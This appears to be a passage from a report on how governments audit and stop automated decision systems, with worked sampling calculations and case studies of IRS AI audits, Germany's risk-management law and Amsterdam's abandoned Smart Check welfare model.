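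Suppose an office sends out 10,000 demands, 200 people appeal and 120 of them win. The office can truthfully say that it reversed only 1.2 per cent of its demands, and a critic that 60 per cent of appeals succeeded. Neither figure shows how many demands were wrong. If officials re-examine 300 of the 9,800 demands that nobody appealed and find 30 wrong, then about 980 more people probably received a wrong demand.

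A reported processing time can leave out most of a delay, depending on when counting starts. TIGTA, the inspector general for tax, sampled 114 identity theft cases that the IRS closed in the 2023 fiscal year. They took an average of 655 days, including 533 days waiting for an employee, according to Biometric Update's *IRS weighs AI triage for identity theft backlog nearing 257,000 cases*. If the IRS had counted from the day an employee received each case, it could have reported about 122 days, close to its target of 120. Three victims waited more than two years for an employee who then resolved the case the same day. The average for closed cases can also rise while the service improves, because clearing an old backlog adds long waits. Managers should therefore also track the age of open cases.

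Comparing groups is harder, because a system can treat two groups equally by one measure and unequally by another. Imagine two groups of 10,000 taxpayers, with serious errors on 5 per cent of returns in the first and 2 per cent in the second. The model flags 90 per cent of wrong returns and 5 per cent of correct ones in both groups, so an honest taxpayer is equally likely to be flagged in either. But 49 per cent of the flags in the first group are right, compared with 27 per cent in the second. An official who trusts all flags equally will therefore wrongly suspect a larger share of the people flagged in the second group. The office has to decide which measure matters most for the step that follows a flag.

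An agency may receive few complaints only because people have nothing to respond to. In November 2024 the IRS dropped its requirement to acknowledge taxpayers' reports of identity theft, and it is not required to send an acknowledgement when it spots a suspected theft itself. MeriTalk reports that the agency has not offered a survey after live chats since September 2022. The IRS classed fewer than half of its 635,684 live chats in 2023 and 2024 as resolved, though TIGTA found the data too poor for a precise rate. The IRS lacks the information to explain why many of the others failed.

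### Errors among the returns nobody flagged

Two models might each flag 67,000 returns, of which 18,000 are seriously wrong, while one misses another 2,000 such returns and the other misses 20,000. Officials who check only the flagged returns cannot tell which model missed more, however carefully they check, because nobody has opened the returns that were missed.

Section 88(5) of Germany's Fiscal Code addresses this problem. It lets tax offices use automated risk management systems to decide which cases need further investigation, and sets four minimum requirements:

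- Random selection must send a sufficient number of cases to officials for a full check.
- Officials must examine whatever the system flags.
- Officials must be able to pick other cases for a full check themselves.
- The tax authorities must regularly review whether the system achieves its aims.

Of the four, only random selection gives an unbiased estimate of what the system misses. Officials who choose cases themselves can act quickly on what they hear. If an official learns that a local builder is paying staff in cash, they can open the file at once, whereas a random draw might not reach that builder for decades. But these cases cannot show how common errors are, because officials chose them on suspicion.

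The law does not define a "sufficient" number. It also forbids publishing details of the system if that could endanger equal and lawful taxation. This restriction makes sense because a taxpayer who knew that the system ignored travel deductions below 3,000 could claim 2,990. But secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the random sample is large enough, so that judgment is left to auditors with access to the system. Germany's federal audit office reported in 2012 that the tax offices were still not ensuring lawful and equal taxation of employees. The report came five years before section 88(5) took effect, so it is evidence of the problem but cannot show whether the four requirements have solved it.

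### How many decisions to check

If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of finding no errors in 300 decisions is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. An office that finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen decisions can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by its size gives approximately this upper limit. If the office finds one error in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

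An office can use the same formula to work out how many decisions it must check to have a good chance of finding an error. If 2 per cent of decisions are wrong, 149 random checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 5 per cent. Finding one error gives only a rough idea of how many there are.

An error rate below 1 per cent among unflagged returns may still be too high. In the earlier audit model with the medium threshold, the system left 933,000 returns unflagged, and 2,000 of these were seriously wrong. More than half the time, a sample of 300 unflagged returns would include none of the 2,000. The office could then say only that it had probably missed fewer than 9,330 wrong returns, which is more than four times the true number. It would need to check about 1,400 returns for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was seriously wrong.

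If the tax authority checked 5,000 unflagged returns, it would expect to find about 11 errors and could estimate that it had missed between 1,000 and 3,700 wrong returns. At an hour each, the checks would occupy just over three officials for a year, compared with the 45 already needed for flagged returns. The extra work is modest, but a manager under pressure to show results may be tempted to move those three officials to the flagged returns, where they would find far more errors.

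These calculations assume that the draw is truly random and that the checkers recognise every error. If they notice only 80 per cent of errors, a clean sample of 300 supports a limit of 1.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The limit also applies only to the population as a whole. A group that makes up 5 per cent of claimants will contribute only about 15 people to a sample of 300, so the office must draw extra cases from small groups to learn much about them.

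### A rule for stopping

The best time to write a stopping rule is before launch, when nobody has yet promised savings based on the system's results. Suppose a benefit agency that lets software reduce payments can tolerate mistakes in 1 per cent of reductions but not in 4 per cent. Each month, experienced officials redo 300 randomly chosen decisions without seeing what the system decided. If eight or more of the system's decisions were wrong, the agency stops all new reductions.

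At a true error rate of 1 per cent, the agency would stop by mistake in slightly more than 1 per cent of months. At 4 per cent, it would stop in the first month about nine times out of ten. A limit of six errors would catch a system with a 4 per cent error rate more reliably, but would also halt one with a 1 per cent rate about once a year. An agency that can easily switch to manual work might prefer the lower limit.

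A monthly sample is too slow to catch a sudden fault. If the number of people flagged doubles overnight after an update, the agency should hold the new cases that day, even if it doesn't yet know whether they are wrong. It can also limit the number of new cases, as Britain's tax authority did when it restarted its child benefit checks at 50 a week, so that a fault affects fewer people before anyone detects it.

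The rule must name the person who carries it out. In the earlier table of responsibilities, this would be the senior responsible owner or a deputy. If there is a good reason to continue despite eight errors, for instance because all eight were underpayments of a few cents, the owner should write down the reason and send it to the audit office the same day. If the owner does nothing, new reductions stop automatically.

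People whose payments the system has already cut also need help. Suppose the officials find 12 errors in a month when the software reduced 6,000 payments. About 240 of the reductions are probably wrong, but the agency has identified only 12 of the people affected. Restoring all 6,000 payments would help the other 228 at once, but would also overpay about 5,760 people, who might have to repay the money later. A good log can help the agency decide whose payments to restore first. If ten of the 12 errors came from one employer that reported its wages twice, the agency can immediately restore payments to everyone who worked there and recheck the rest, starting with the people in greatest hardship. If the errors have no common cause, it should restore everyone's payments and promise not to reclaim the money paid during the recheck.

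To reverse payment reductions made by the software, the agency must record the previous amount, the date and the reason for each one, and rehearse restoring the old amounts. If it can't restore a hundred test payments within a few days, it isn't ready to let software reduce real ones. For tax debts, the agency should also suspend collection, interest and the deadline for appeals when it stops the system. A manager outside the team that runs the system should decide when to restart it, after a check of a fresh sample confirms that the fault is gone.

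### Five high-impact uses at the IRS

American federal agencies already have a rule for when to stop using an AI system. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose use by an agency could have significant effects. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices, which include a documented assessment of the system's purpose, data quality and possible effects. National Law Review also lists human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal or obtain a remedy.

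An agency must have a plan to discontinue a high-impact system if it does not perform well enough, and to keep it out of use until it complies. If the agency cannot reduce the risks properly, it must give up the system altogether. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, quotes a duty to "safely discontinue" functions that do not comply. Agencies can waive the minimum practices, but must publicly report and justify each waiver.

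The audit of five IRS uses of AI tested how these rules worked in practice. Targeted News Service gives its title as *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices* and its date as 24 September 2026. All five uses were high-impact and already in operation, so the two without a documented impact assessment had missed the April deadline. The IRS had completed assessments for the other three under older guidance that the memorandum replaced.

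Four of the five uses had no records of data quality tests. The fifth had documents describing its tests, changes, oversight and validation, so good records were possible. According to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, managers "did not prioritize documenting or standardizing" the checks that teams said they had made. The checks may have been thorough, but without a record, a new analyst can't repeat them to see whether the data have deteriorated.

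TIGTA recommended that the IRS complete proper assessments and standardise the data checks. It did not recommend suspending the two uses that lacked assessments. The IRS agreed to both recommendations and said it had introduced standard data checks on 13 July. It promised to finish the assessments by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline, but there is so far no public confirmation that it did.

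The IRS has a partial excuse, because its managers said the Treasury had not sent them guidance on the memorandum by July. Suspending the models might also have done harm, since the IRS would have had to choose cases by some other method, perhaps one that nobody had assessed either. A public waiver would have suited this situation, because the agency would have had to explain why continuing was safer than stopping. Instead, the deadline passed and the two systems kept running without the assessments that the stopping rule depends on.

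Agencies can also avoid the rule by not classifying a system as high-impact. The Small Business Administration signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Its managers said the pilot was not high-impact, although the model might flag loans as fraudulent. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, the inspector general disagreed and noted that the pilot was missing from the agency's AI inventory. The managers who want to use a system should not make the final decision on its classification.

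Inspectors general cannot examine every system. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, counts 3,611 reported federal uses of AI, of which agencies class 445 as high-impact. He proposes a file for each system used in an administrative action, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an update changed the rule a system applies, the agency would have to follow a formal process, as it would for changing the rule itself. Courts would give more weight to decisions made with properly audited systems. Because one evaluation can serve thousands of decisions, Caputo expects the cost of oversight to grow more slowly than the number of cases.

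His plan would give agencies a reason to keep the records that were missing for four of the five IRS uses. However, an audit of the whole system cannot settle an individual case. Courts could reasonably rely on an audit to decide whether the model was fit to select returns, but they should look at the bank's papers to decide whether the taxpayer with the shared account owes 690.

### Amsterdam abandons Smart Check

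Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, a system its own staff had carefully designed to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports reconstructed the project in 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city chose a model whose workings staff could inspect, left out characteristics such as nationality and gender, and consulted outside experts and welfare recipients.

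When the developers tested the first version on past cases, it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The difference shrank after they gave some of the training cases more weight than others. In the city's 2023 trial on real applications, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it did no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city ended the project that November.

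The pilot revealed problems that the tests on past cases had missed, probably because new applicants differed from the people the city had investigated before. Some of the differences between groups may also have been due to chance. In a hypothetical pilot with 600 women and 600 men, the system wrongly flags 60 women and 45 men. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in eight even if the system treated both groups alike. The city would need a longer pilot to be sure of a bias, but the model did not beat the caseworkers, and that was reason enough to stop.

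Stopping was also fairly easy because the caseworkers were still there to take over, whereas Denmark's debt collectors had already gone when their system failed. But abandoning Smart Check did not make the old way of choosing applicants fair. Caseworkers can misjudge groups too, and the city should measure their false positives and missed cases just as strictly.

### When software takes many steps between approvals

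Smart Check only made a recommendation about an application. Newer systems can carry out a series of steps, each depending on the last, without a person approving each one. Rystrøm and colleagues treat such "agentic" systems as a separate category because they affect accountability and other public values differently.

In November 2026 the IRS was piloting an agentic AI tool for suspected fraud cases. Existing models flag unusual returns and compare them with other data. The new tool would then read and summarise what the taxpayer sends in, build a case and pass it to an employee, who would decide. Jim Clifford, the IRS official who described the pilot, said judgements would always remain with people, according to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*.

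Preparing a case also involves judgement, however. Suppose the taxpayer with the shared account sends a three-page letter and mentions the sister on the second page. The software summarises it as "Taxpayer disputes the interest and provides no receipts for travel." The employee has 15 minutes, sees a tidy file and confirms the demand for 690. The employee made that decision without the one fact that mattered, because the software had left it out. A review at the end of the process will not catch such an omission unless the employee also reads the original letter.

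Small errors also add up over many steps. If each of eight steps is right 98 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all eight will be right in only about 85 per cent of cases. Having someone approve every step is rarely practical. A system that takes 20 steps in each of 1,000 cases a week would need 20,000 approvals. At 30 seconds each, which leaves little time to think about any of them, the approvals would take about 167 hours a week.

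Managers therefore have to do more of the oversight before the system starts, by deciding what it may do alone. In the fraud pilot, they could let it read, sort and draft, but require an employee's approval before it sends a letter, starts a deadline, holds a refund or changes a taxpayer's record. These steps affect people outside the office or are hard to undo. The limits need to be specific. The Treasury's inventory describes another planned IRS tool, which checks the code that runs the agency's cloud systems, as making "bounded decisions" with human accountability "at all levels". An auditor could not test that description without a list of the decisions and their bounds.

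Even steps that look clerical can have serious effects. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* describes a tool, not yet in use in January 2026, that would route scanned letters from taxpayers. If it sent a reply to the wrong queue, the next system might record that the taxpayer had never answered. The office could catch this error by searching all its queues before acting on a missing reply.

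The case for such tools is still strong. The victims of identity theft in TIGTA's sample spent most of their wait in a queue, and software that prepared their files might have shortened it by months. To check the software's work, officials could compare its summaries with the original letters in 149 randomly chosen cases a month. If it leaves out a decisive fact in 2 per cent of cases, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such omission. The office also needs to be able to stop the software partway through a case, cancel letters it has queued but not sent, and suspend any deadlines it has started.
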